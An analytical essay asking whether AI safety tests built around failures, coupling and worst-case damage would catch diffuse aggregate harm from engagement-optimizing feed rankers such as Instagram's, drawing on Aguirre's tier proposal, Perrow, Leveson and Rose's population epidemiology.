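# Diffuse aggregate harm from narrow AI: engagement-driven recommender systems as a test of safety criteria

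## Narrow AI, engagement feeds and the rules that would exempt them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to look through. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products and music services use them to pick the next song, but those with the widest reach run social media feeds, the scrolling streams of posts and videos on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The feed ranker is the part of such a system that scores candidate posts and puts them in order. On most large platforms, the score depends heavily on predictions of the user's engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares.

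A feed ranker is a narrow AI, meaning that developers train it for one task or a small family of tasks and would have to retrain it to do anything else. Specifically, it is a narrow optimizer, an AI system that raises one measurable quantity within one kind of task, as a chess program raises its chance of winning. A feed ranker raises engagement, usually by combining several predicted actions into a single score.

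Some proposals for regulating AI would restrict general, autonomous systems and leave narrow ones mostly free. The reasoning is that a narrow system can fail only within its own domain, so a regulator can judge it by its coupling (how quickly and strongly a change in one part affects other parts) and by the worst damage one failure could do. Engagement feeds are hard to judge this way because critics accuse them of doing harm while working exactly as their designers intended, for example by making very many people slightly angrier or less happy. Such harm, if it exists, is diffuse aggregate harm, meaning serious total harm made up of many effects that are each too small or too uncertain to count as an incident. Researchers disagree about whether feeds cause it and how much of it is due to the algorithm. The open questions are whether the harm is real and whether rules built around failures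 would catch it.

### One feed and its reach

Instagram is a convenient example because Meta reports on it every quarter. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users and that Facebook had been above that mark for a while. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta still has widest social media reach*, counted all users, daily or not, and gave more than 3 billion each for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. From July to September, an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one Meta app each day, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. That last figure overstates the audience for ranked feeds because it includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages.

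Instagram's rankers choose from two pools of posts, one from friends and accounts the user follows and the other from creators the user does not follow. On the same July call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations in Feed, the main stream, and Reels, the stream of short videos. Li also described the company's largest single improvement to Reels ranking so far, which raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15%. No user could notice a change of that size, but if each of 2 billion daily users opens the app just once a day, the increase comes to about 3 million extra sessions a day.

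Extra sessions are not harm, and Li took the new ranker's gains in reshares and time spent as strong signs that it matched posts to people better. That inference uses engagement as a measurable proxy for what is wanted, and much of the dispute over feeds is about how good a proxy it is. People can spend longer on something without being glad of it afterwards. Users do have some say, since Instagram now has a page where they can describe in plain words what they would like to see, but no person approves each choice the system makes. More than half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed is less than a day old, and the largest ranking models now identify promising new videos as soon as they appear.

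### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human*, a prominent proposal to favour narrow AI by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), argues for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and anything smarter, and for building controllable "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the greatest danger in systems that combine all three at a high level, as only humans now do. Most existing software has only one or two of these properties, and Aguirre considers it manageable for that reason. A footnote includes "newsfeed algorithms" among the narrow AI that people already use every day without thinking about it.

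*Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* turn this picture into draft rules, and much depends on what counts as "strong" in each property.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. A system also qualifies if someone could easily adapt it to do so. Aguirre's examples are self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and programs that label images do not qualify.

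Strong generality means a wide scope of application, success at tasks nobody deliberately trained the model to do, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 has this property, but self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, do not.

A system counts as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at just the tasks it does best, so AlphaFold qualifies on proteins alone. Only a general model has to reach expert level across a broad range of tasks.

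The number of strong properties then determines the system's risk tier, except for the top tier, which depends on the amount of computation. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case for approval by national authorities |
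| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, plus independent audits, all subject to national approval |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk of major harm, plus specifications such as controllability and a permanent off-switch |
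| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibition until countries agree to lift the cap | Same prohibition |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The developer writes it and so bears the burden of proof.

Another version of the table appeared a month earlier in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre is affiliated with the institute, a nonprofit, but his essay is not its official position. The triggers are the same in both versions, but the institute's tier 1 is stricter. Every tier 1 system would need a safety audit by national authorities, including tests in which people deliberately attack it to find faults. In Aguirre's version, a tier 1 system might face that much scrutiny or none.

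### Where a feed ranker would fall

A feed ranker looks narrow because it orders posts and cannot write an essay or drive a car. That classification is less clear than it was in 2025, because Meta now runs every public Feed and Reels post on Instagram through a large language model that analyses its topic and tone, and the ranker can use the results. Meta is also developing foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) to recommend posts and ads together. A language model on its own is strongly general by Aguirre's definition, but here it is one component of a system that still does one kind of job, so "narrow" remains the natural reading. A regulator who classified systems by their most general component might instead put the ranker in tier 3.

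It is also fairly clear that the ranker is strong in intelligence. It is best at predicting what people will do with a post, and no human editor could make such predictions for 2 billion people a day. A close friend might better predict how one person will respond to a single video, but Aguirre compares systems with experts, and the footnote on newsfeeds is attached to a sentence about narrow systems that outperform humans at their assigned tasks. So the ranker is strong in at least one property, which puts it in tier 1.

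Whether a feed ranker also reaches tier 2 depends on its autonomy, and the definitions support either answer. Like a trading bot, it makes an enormous number of decisions that take effect immediately, without anyone checking each one. Engineers choose the objective and monitor the averages. But a ranker also resembles an image classifier, because it computes scores in response to a request and need not plan over many steps. Aguirre elsewhere describes passive AI as the kind that mainly provides information and leaves the action to the user. A company could describe a feed the same way, since users decide what to watch and when to stop.

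The ranker seems closer to the trading bot than to the classifier. A classifier's label usually goes to a person or another system that decides what to do with it, whereas the ranker's ordering directly determines what 2 billion people see first. Still, the text requires many-step tasks or complex actions, and a lawyer for the platform could plausibly argue that sorting a list is neither. The company would have reason to argue this, since a tier 1 classification exempts it from registration and from the duty to put a bound on the risk.

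### What counts as major harm

If the regulator chose tier 2, the developer would have to show that the risk of "major harm", a term the appendixes do not define, was below an authorized level. The Future of Life Institute compares this duty to two others. The operator of a nuclear power plant must submit a study that puts the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year, and the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug only if its quantified side effects stay below an acceptable level.

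A safety test modeled on nuclear meltdowns would treat a feed very differently from one modeled on drug side effects. A meltdown is a single event at a particular place and time. A ranker would probably pass a test for such events, because it is hard to identify a moment when Instagram's ordering of videos becomes a catastrophe. Side effects are measured as rates in a population. A drug can raise the frequency of strokes among its users even if no doctor can say which strokes it caused, and regulators detect the increase by comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. If "major harm" includes harm added up across a population, a platform would have to estimate how much depression or political violence its ranker adds and then show that the amount was tolerable. There are no agreed estimates of this kind for any feed.

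The safety regulation in Aguirre's essay is for "large-scale acute risks", and Aguirre expects rules against "pervasive but less acute risks" to vary between jurisdictions. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert AI for virology should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, so a system's narrowness need not decide its tier. But the danger in that example is acute, and Aguirre does not explain in the footnote how a regulator would recognise a slow one.

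Aguirre designed the tiers to stop AGI and states that AI governance will need far more than them. The essay also acknowledges that tools can cause harm. Aguirre claims only that tool AI is not *inherently* unsafe, comparing it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and the chapter *Engineering the future* mentions addictive feed algorithms as a present problem. A gap in the tiers would therefore not prove that Aguirre overlooked feeds. It would matter most if legislators adopted the tiers as a general measure of which AI is dangerous.

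### The safe harbors

Liability is the other half of the scheme. *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* propose treating the operation of an advanced system that is highly general, capable and autonomous as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that also covers activities such as using explosives. The developer would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could seek the full sum from any company involved. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

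A safe harbor is a rule that exempts a class of systems from such treatment. Aguirre proposes several, and a system needs to qualify for only one. It qualifies if it is "weak" (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), "narrow" (limited to a small, fixed set of tasks that its makers designed and trained it for) or "passive" (barely able to act without direct human control). Systems that use little computation or carry a guarantee of safety also qualify. The developer has to present a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor, except under the computation rule, which requires only credible estimates. A feed ranker is too good at its job to be weak. It might or might not be passive, just as it might or might not be autonomous, but it would have a strong claim to be narrow.

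Developers who qualify for the safe harbor can still be held liable under the ordinary rule, which in the United States is mostly liability for fault. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Existing regulation also still applies. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars, which would remain subject to all their current rules but be exempt from the enhanced liability.

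Aguirre thinks the ordinary rule gives inadequate protection against the most dangerous AI, because fault is hard to trace in complex systems and because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines too small to matter much to large companies. The first objection applies at least as well to a feed, where there may be no faulty decision among the billions of rankings. The second looks weaker than it did in 2025, because in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The resulting third-quarter charge, as Veiga reported, was $9.89 billion, slightly more than Meta's net income for that quarter.

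### An older version of the worry

Contributors to AI safety forums were discussing YouTube in similar terms years before Aguirre's essay. They imagined a recommender whose objective is watch time, in a world where computers get faster and human willpower gets weaker. People might end up watching videos for most of the day. Yet the recommender would not resist being switched off, gather resources or redesign itself, so by the usual signs of dangerous AI it would still look like a tool. A limit on viewing time, perhaps enforced by showing random videos after some number of minutes, would prevent the worst of this, but it would do little about subtler effects, such as recommendations that keep returning viewers to whatever they watched before.

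The objection that governments would ban YouTube long before the damage became catastrophic is a good one if YouTube consumed people's whole days, because everyone would notice. It is less reassuring about an effect the size of Meta's 0.15%, which nobody could detect in their own life and which researchers would need an enormous sample to measure.

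## What tests of coupling and worst-case damage measure

The idea of judging a technology by its coupling and worst-case damage comes largely from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led him to ask why complicated systems can fail disastrously even when nobody has done anything very wrong. He then wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), about nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams. Researchers have since adapted its concepts to AI, and their tests rely on some of his assumptions about what harm looks like.

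### Perrow's theory of accidents

*Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's account for a university course, describes how several small faults brought Three Mile Island close to catastrophe. Pumps in a cooling circuit stopped and emergency pumps started, but no water got through because workers had closed the valves in front of the emergency pumps during maintenance two days earlier. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, while a control panel light suggested that it had shut. All this happened within 13 seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the reactor's coolant.

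Perrow's later encyclopedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, notes that three of the four failures had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they melted more than half of the core. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the design makes such accidents inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare.

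Systems are prone to these accidents if they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can show up far from its source. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where everyone can see how a stoppage will affect the next station.

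In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only backups are those the designers built in. A loosely coupled system has slack, and people can improvise. Coupling is separate from whether a system is linear or complex. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because once it breaks nobody can hold the water back. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because its staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

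Perrow distinguishes accidents from incidents by how far the damage spreads. Damage confined to a single part, or to one unit made up of several parts, is an incident. An accident damages a larger subsystem or the whole system and disrupts what the system produces. By this definition, an engagement feed that made its users miserable would not have had an accident, because it would still produce ranked lists that hold people's attention.

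Perrow also considers a system's catastrophic potential, roughly whether it could kill hundreds of people at once or badly damage the lives of many more. He advises abandoning, sharply scaling back or redesigning systems that have high catastrophic potential and are also complex and tightly coupled.

Coupling helps predict what kind of accident a system will have, but it is a poor guide to how many people the system will hurt. Perrow rates mining as fairly loosely coupled. The blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), which collects extracts from the book's second edition, includes the case of a worker crushed by a reversing bulldozer at a Wyoming uranium mine. Perrow found no system accidents among such cases, yet mines can kill many people one or two at a time. Petrochemical plants are complex and tightly coupled, but Perrow judged that they had added very little to human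 suffering compared with other disasters.

### Did Perrow exclude harm that happens by design?

Perrow qualifies his remark about petrochemical plants with "though we are excluding air pollution and other forms of contamination here." The university review goes further, stating that Perrow explicitly leaves out the main harms of burning fossil fuels, such as greenhouse gases and toxic smoke, because they are diffuse and happen by design.

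The book's wording supports only part of this. The qualification sets pollution aside in a comparison of death tolls from explosions, and the reviewer appears to have inferred the reason about design from Perrow's definition of a high-risk system. That definition begins with hundreds of deaths "in one blow", but it also includes systems that could shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions, which fairly describes the effects of air pollution. *Accidents, Normal* also counts the contamination of large areas of land as catastrophic.

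Perrow also described a slow harm that did not depend on anything breaking. In the 1960s the US Army disposed of a large amount of contaminated water from a weapons plant near Denver by forcing it into a well two miles deep. Small earthquakes began six weeks later in an area that had not had one for 81 years. People suspected the well within a year, but the army denied that it could be the cause and kept pumping. The tremors stopped about two years after the pumping did. The well had worked as a means of disposal. Perrow calls such unexpected links between a technology and its surroundings "eco-system accidents" and observes that they can be hard to trace to their source.

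Perrow did not dismiss diffuse harm, but his theory's best-known chart has only complexity and coupling as axes. A technology's position on the chart does not indicate how much harm it does on an ordinary day.

### A scoring scheme for AI

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's concepts into a form an analyst can fill in before an AI system goes wrong. The analyst first lists the system's "targets", the things its output can affect. For a robot vacuum cleaner, these are its own movement and the cleanliness of the floor. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend choosing targets at many different scales.

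Four of the fields concern whether people could step in to prevent an accident:

- time delay, or how long the AI takes to have a significant effect on the target;
- observability, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are obvious;
- human attention, or how much time operators spend monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong;
- correctability, from 0 to 5, which is high if operators can switch the AI off without disruption or bring in a backup quickly.

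The analyst then estimates the maximum damage the component could do by itself. Since the true worst case would be extremely unlikely, Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI and is trying to do as much harm as possible. They treat this estimate as an upper limit and expect real accidents to do much less damage.

Two grids complete the assessment. The first combines coupling with the complexity of interactions to give the risk of a system accident. High coupling with complex interactions scores "catastrophic", while low coupling scores "medium" if the interactions are complex and "low" otherwise. The second grid combines the system's energy level with its knowledge gap, the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. It gives a grade for the likely damage and a number for how far removed from the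 system the victims could be: operators (1), other staff and users (2), bystanders (3) or future generations (4).

The scores in Williams and Yampolskiy's scheme trigger recommendations, such as adding an oversight component if the delay is very short and observability is poor. A system "passes" only in the sense that it triggers few of them. Williams and Yampolskiy put the effects of AI on society and culture outside the scope of their paper, but they say that their scheme can classify recommendation algorithms and that losses to "information quality" have real effects even if an AI can act only on social media.

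### Scoring a trading bot and a feed ranker

The table applies the scheme to a bot that trades shares and to a feed ranker like Instagram's. The ranker appears twice because the choice of target changes the result. Asterisks mark judgments that another analyst could reasonably dispute. The other entries follow from how the systems work or from Williams and Yampolskiy's definitions, examples and grids.

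| Field | Trading bot: orders sent to the exchange | Feed ranker: order of posts on the screen | Feed ranker: users' mood over the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Milliseconds | Under a second | Months or years* |
| Observability (0–5) | 2* | 2* | 1* |
| Human attention | All trading hours* | All day, mostly to averages* | A survey every few months* |
| Correctability (0–5) | 3* | 5* | 5* |
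| Maximum damage | Most of the firm's capital* | A few hours of bad posts and lost advertising* | Unknown |
| Coupling | High | Low* | Low* |
| Interactions | Complex* | Moderate* | Complex |
| Risk of system accident | Catastrophic | Low | Medium |
| Energy level | Low | Low | Low |
| Knowledge gap | Low* | Low* | High* |
| Damage and furthest victims | Low, users | Low, users | Medium, future generations |

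The ranker looks much safer than the bot in the first two columns. Both systems act almost instantly, but a mistaken order can set off other traders' programs before anyone sees it, and the firm usually can't take back a completed trade. A bad ranking on one phone has no immediate effect on other phones and disappears when the user refreshes the app. If the whole ranker broke, the company could return to last week's version or show posts in order of date. This comparison of breakdowns seems right to me, even if individual scores are off by a point or two.

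In the third column, the long delay counts in the ranker's favour, because the scheme recommends adding oversight only if the delay is very short. Correctability stays high because it depends mainly on whether the AI can be replaced, and a company can easily replace a ranker even if it cannot undo years of low mood. But the high knowledge gap raises the damage grade and extends the possible victims to future generations. If the damage could be significant, Williams and Yampolskiy consider an ethics committee "absolutely necessary". An analyst using their scheme can therefore flag a feed as dangerous, but only by treating mood as a target and admitting how little anyone knows about the effect. A company assessing its own product would have reasons to avoid both, and it could point out that effects on society are out of scope.

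The low coupling scores are the most open to challenge. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves gave a high coupling score to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, because "interactions on a social network are highly coupled". If the ranker's coupling were also scored high, its accident risk would rise from low to high for the order of posts, and from medium to catastrophic for mood. A later section considers which score is right for feeds.

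Even so, Tay received the lowest damage grade, with harm limited to users, because "energy level" refers to physical energy and a chatbot has hardly any. The trading bot received the same grade, although a market crash would also hurt people who don't own shares.

The maximum damage is also debatable. A hostile person in control of Instagram's ranker could show incitement or false alarms to 2 billion people, and the modest figure in the table is based on the assumption that the company would regain control within hours. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that such estimates are very difficult. They estimate that a robot vacuum could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but their footnote describes a similar robot that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Even a perfect estimate would only measure the harm from sabotage, while critics of feeds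 are worried about harm from ordinary use.

### Bounded and interruptible effects

A proposal that circulated on AI safety forums in early 2025 takes a different approach to a similar test. It covers "bounded AI", meaning systems, such as AlphaFold, that are capable enough to be very useful in some domain but too limited elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to show that the system's effects stay within safe limits, both inside and outside the domain, and that people could interrupt those effects before they escalated into disaster. Less certain limits would require stronger means of interruption.

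Limits should be stricter outside the domain than inside it, since people usually have less control there. Ideally, nothing that happens inside could spread outward. This separation makes sense for a program that predicts protein shapes, whose output stays on a computer until a scientist uses it. It is harder to apply to a feed. If the domain is "ordering posts", every effect that matters, good or bad, is outside it, in users' minds and in what they do next. If the domain is "what people see and talk about", the effects are inside, but the domain is so large that nobody could state its safe limits.

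A strict regulator could use this test against feeds, because a system qualifies only if its specification is enough to show that it will not do unacceptable damage. No platform can offer that assurance about depression or political violence. A lenient regulator could reply that the proposal's main example of unacceptable damage is catastrophe, that a ranker cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and that the company can switch it off in minutes. The lenient reading assumes that effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable and that people who notice them can still prevent the worst, as the proposal's supporters acknowledge.

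### What a good score assumes

A good score on tests like these shows that a system is safe only if four assumptions hold.

1. Harm starts with a failure. If a ranker raises engagement exactly as its engineers intended, and users are less happy as a result, there is no fault for anyone to find or fix.

2. Someone notices the harm before it becomes unacceptable. People soon notice a market crash, but they may not notice a small rise in the rate of a common illness such as depression.

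3. Slow harm leaves time to correct it. This is often true, and it is a large part of why loose coupling makes systems safer. But somebody has to use the time, and the army at Denver did not. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about the effects of Instagram's engagement algorithms on teenage girls.

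4. The worst single event limits the total. A cap on one event is no cap on the sum of many. If an ordinary day of ranking did a thousandth of the harm of the worst imaginable day, ordinary use would catch up in less than three years.

The assumptions fit a trading bot fairly well, since its losses usually follow an error and show up in the firm's accounts almost at once. They would also fit a feed if its critics were wrong, because a feed that did no steady harm could hurt people only if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. The tests give the same score whether or not the steady harm exists, so they cannot settle the dispute about feeds.

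### Starting from losses

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an approach that drops the first assumption. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) praises Perrow for identifying complexity and coupling as sources of risk, but objects that even he seems to think an accident requires something to fail.

Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced a stray signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other. According to Dulac and colleagues, in most accidents involving software, the program does what its programmers intended, but they were wrong about what it should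 do. Backups help little in such cases, because a second ranker with the same objective would make much the same choices as the first.

Kroll and colleagues cite *Normal Accidents* for the view that correctly working components can produce a disaster. Perrow's own summary in *Accidents, Normal* supports Leveson's reading instead, because it describes system accidents as two or more failures that interact. The Denver earthquakes, however, suggest that his interests went beyond that definition.

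Leveson's method, systems safety, begins with a list of losses to prevent. The analyst works back from each loss to the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to it, and then to constraints that keep the system out of those states. For the lander, the loss to prevent is that of the spacecraft, the hazard is an engine stopping in mid-air, and the constraint is that the engines must run until the lander reaches the surface. The analyst also asks who enforces each constraint and what information they receive.

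That last question often matters most. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested water, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the relevant ministries. Dulac and colleagues trace the disaster partly to this missing feedback, which left officials unable to do their job. A platform has a similar gap if its engineers learn within days whether a new ranker has increased sessions but have no comparable way to learn whether it has increased depression.

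Kroll and colleagues apply systems safety to AI in general. The "AUC" in their title is a common measure of a model's predictive accuracy. One of their cases resembles a recommender feed more closely than a reactor does. A health-care program in the United States selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Because of social inequalities, much less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. It could have underestimated them even if it had predicted every patient's costs correctly. The developers had worried about bias, but did not see that their choice of proxy was hiding it.

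A coupling score would probably have missed this problem, but an analyst who had listed "sick patients go without care" as a loss would have had a reason to look for it. Systems safety depends on that list, so if a platform does not count additional depression as a loss, its analysts may never look for it, however good their method is. Most of the examples in both papers are sudden disasters, such as the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown, so there is less evidence that the method works for slow harm than its definitions might suggest.

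Aggregate harm is also a less convenient basis for regulation than coupling or maximum damage. An official can estimate those two from a description of a system, which is roughly what the official needs to assign it to a tier or a safe harbor. To enforce a limit on how much depression a ranker may add, the official would need an agreed estimate of that effect, which does not yet exist for any feed.

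## How small effects add up to serious harm

Estimating a feed's total harm would require combining effects on billions of people, most of whom would say that nothing had happened to them. This is difficult partly because small effects can add up in several ways, and partly because philosophers disagree about whether an effect that nobody can feel is a harm.

### What counts as diffuse aggregate harm

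Diffuse aggregate harm must be serious in total, even though no single effect on one person at one time counts as an incident. The total is the harm beyond what a realistic alternative, such as a chronological feed, would cause.

A small effect on each person is different from a small risk of serious harm to each person. Suppose a feed makes 100 million teenagers very slightly sadder. Now suppose it instead raises each teenager's risk of suicide by one in a million. Almost all of them come to no harm, but about 100 die, and nobody can tell which deaths the feed caused. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives the example of a dose of radiation that causes cancer many years later, when the victim certainly perceives the harm but cannot perceive its cause.

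The effects that make up diffuse harm can be independent of each other. A feed may affect a user in Lagos and a user in Lima separately, in which case protecting one does not protect the other. In a cascade, by contrast, one failure causes the next, as when a power station breaks down and the extra load brings down others on the grid, so engineers who stop it early prevent the later failures.

A single fault can also affect many devices at once. If a software update silenced the morning alarm on 50 million phones, most owners would lose very little, but the total harm might still be serious. Engineers could find the fault and fix it the same day, though. A feed that caused diffuse harm by successfully pursuing its objective would have no such fault to fix.

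A rare catastrophe can have the same average toll as a diffuse harm. A plant with a 1% chance each year of an explosion that kills 10,000 people would kill 100 people a year on average, the same as the imaginary feed if it added its one-in-a-million risk every year. In most years the plant would kill nobody, and everybody would know if it exploded. The feed would kill close to 100 people every year, but those deaths would appear only as a slightly higher figure in suicide statistics that already vary from year to year.

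Accidents can have diffuse effects too. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) begins with the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion, which allegedly had slightly harmful but painless and imperceptible effects on many people, though investigators at least knew where to start looking.

### Sums, thresholds and feedback

Small effects can add up in at least four ways, the simplest of which is summing. If a feed made each of its 2 billion daily users lose one minute of sleep a day, together they would lose about 3,800 years of sleep every day. Summing works if the size of each effect doesn't depend on how many others there are. Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) calls such effects "purely additive". Summing across people is usually more reliable than summing over time, because a person may get used to something and be less affected on the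 thousandth day than on the first.

Other effects do nothing until they cross a threshold. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a village that lives off a small lake. Taking one extra fish doesn't affect the fish population's ability to reproduce, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes and everybody suffers. Elections have thresholds too. If a feed moved 10,000 voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 20,000 votes. Most national elections would have the same winner as before, but one decided by 15,000 votes might not. A researcher who measured only the average effect per voter would get the same tiny number in both cases.

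Feedback between people can make the total effect larger than the sum of the direct effects. Suppose each unit of anger a feed produces in one person leads to half a unit among the people who read that person's posts, and they pass on half of theirs. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. If people pass on a fraction *r*, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the direct effect, so passing on nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. At *r* = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit, although in practice people losing interest or logging off would limit the growth.

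Some evidence supports one link in this chain. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite research in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online later expressed more of it. Li and colleagues point out that this finding concerns what people write and does not directly measure how angry they feel. They also note that other experiences can weaken such a spiral, so *r* could be small. If *r* is large, an experiment that changes one user's feed will miss most of the effect, because the user's friends still have the old feed.

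### A small shift in a whole population

The fourth, less obvious way depends on how traits are distributed. Many traits roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and few are far from it. The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points, which no one would notice in themselves or a friend.

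Suppose that scores for low mood are normally distributed, that a score more than two standard deviations above the average counts as severe, and that a feed raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. The share of people with severely low mood then rises from 2.28% to 2.87%, or from 1 − Φ(2) to 1 − Φ(1.9), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In a population of 100 million, that is nearly 600,000 more people, an increase of about 26%. The proportional increase is larger for higher cutoffs, reaching about 38% at three standard deviations.

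The result depends on the direction of the effects and on who receives them:

| Effect of the feed | Change in the average | Share beyond two standard deviations | Extra severe cases per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.28% | 0 |
| Everyone 0.1 worse | 0.1 worse | 2.87% | +597,000 |
| Everyone 0.1 better | 0.1 better | 1.79% | −489,000 |
| Half 0.1 worse, half 0.1 better | 0 | 2.33% | +54,000 |
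| A random tenth 1.0 worse, the rest unaffected | 0.1 worse | 3.63% | +1,359,000 |

The second and last rows have the same average effect, but concentrating it in a tenth of the population more than doubles the number of extra cases. If that tenth were the happiest people, there might be almost no extra cases. An average effect close to zero is therefore compatible with serious harm, a real benefit or little change. These calculations describe an imaginary feed, and later sections cover the effects that researchers have measured.

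The idea that a small shift in a whole population can matter more than a large risk to a few people comes from *Sick individuals and sick populations*, by the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985). Rose compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Blood pressure varied about as much within each group, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher could learn exactly why one Londoner had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

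Rose also showed that people at low risk can account for most cases. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and so 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had 13% of the cases. If harm from feeds followed the same pattern, a platform that protected only its most vulnerable users would leave most of the harm in place. It might not follow that pattern, and then protecting vulnerable users would be the better policy.

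Harm from a cause that reaches everyone is hard to detect. Rose observed that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers using the usual studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the sick and the healthy would differ only in susceptibility. In a school where nearly every pupil uses the same feed, comparing pupils could fail in the same way. Rose's remedy was to compare whole populations, or the same population at different times. But populations also differ in many other ways. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, notes that researchers are traditionally suspicious of such comparisons because the people who were exposed may not be the ones who got ill.

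Marmot gives an example of how a major cause can look minor. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, mostly because most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. A critic of feeds can fairly cite this against anyone who dismisses a cause because it explains little of the variation. But the example doesn't help show that feeds are a major cause, since a minor cause would also explain little of the variation.

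Small benefits add up too. If a feed gives 2 billion people a few minutes of pleasure a day or keeps them in touch with a cousin abroad, the total could be enormous, and a fair account has to include it. Attempts to fix the feed can also do small harms that add up. Rose described a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one patient in 1,000 each year. Rose thought that removing an unnatural exposure was generally safer than adding a new protection. It is debatable whether a regulator who replaces one ranking method with another is removing an exposure or adding a protection.

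### Whether imperceptible harms count

Parfit used imaginary cases to challenge the common belief that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects on others if none of them could ever notice a difference. In one case, each of a thousand torturers has a victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but each victim ends the day in severe pain. If imperceptible effects did not count, none of the turns would be wrong, so none of the torturers would have done anything wrong.

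In the better-known case of the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but now no torturer makes any of them noticeably worse off. Parfit thought the torturers were acting just as wrongly as when each had a victim to himself.

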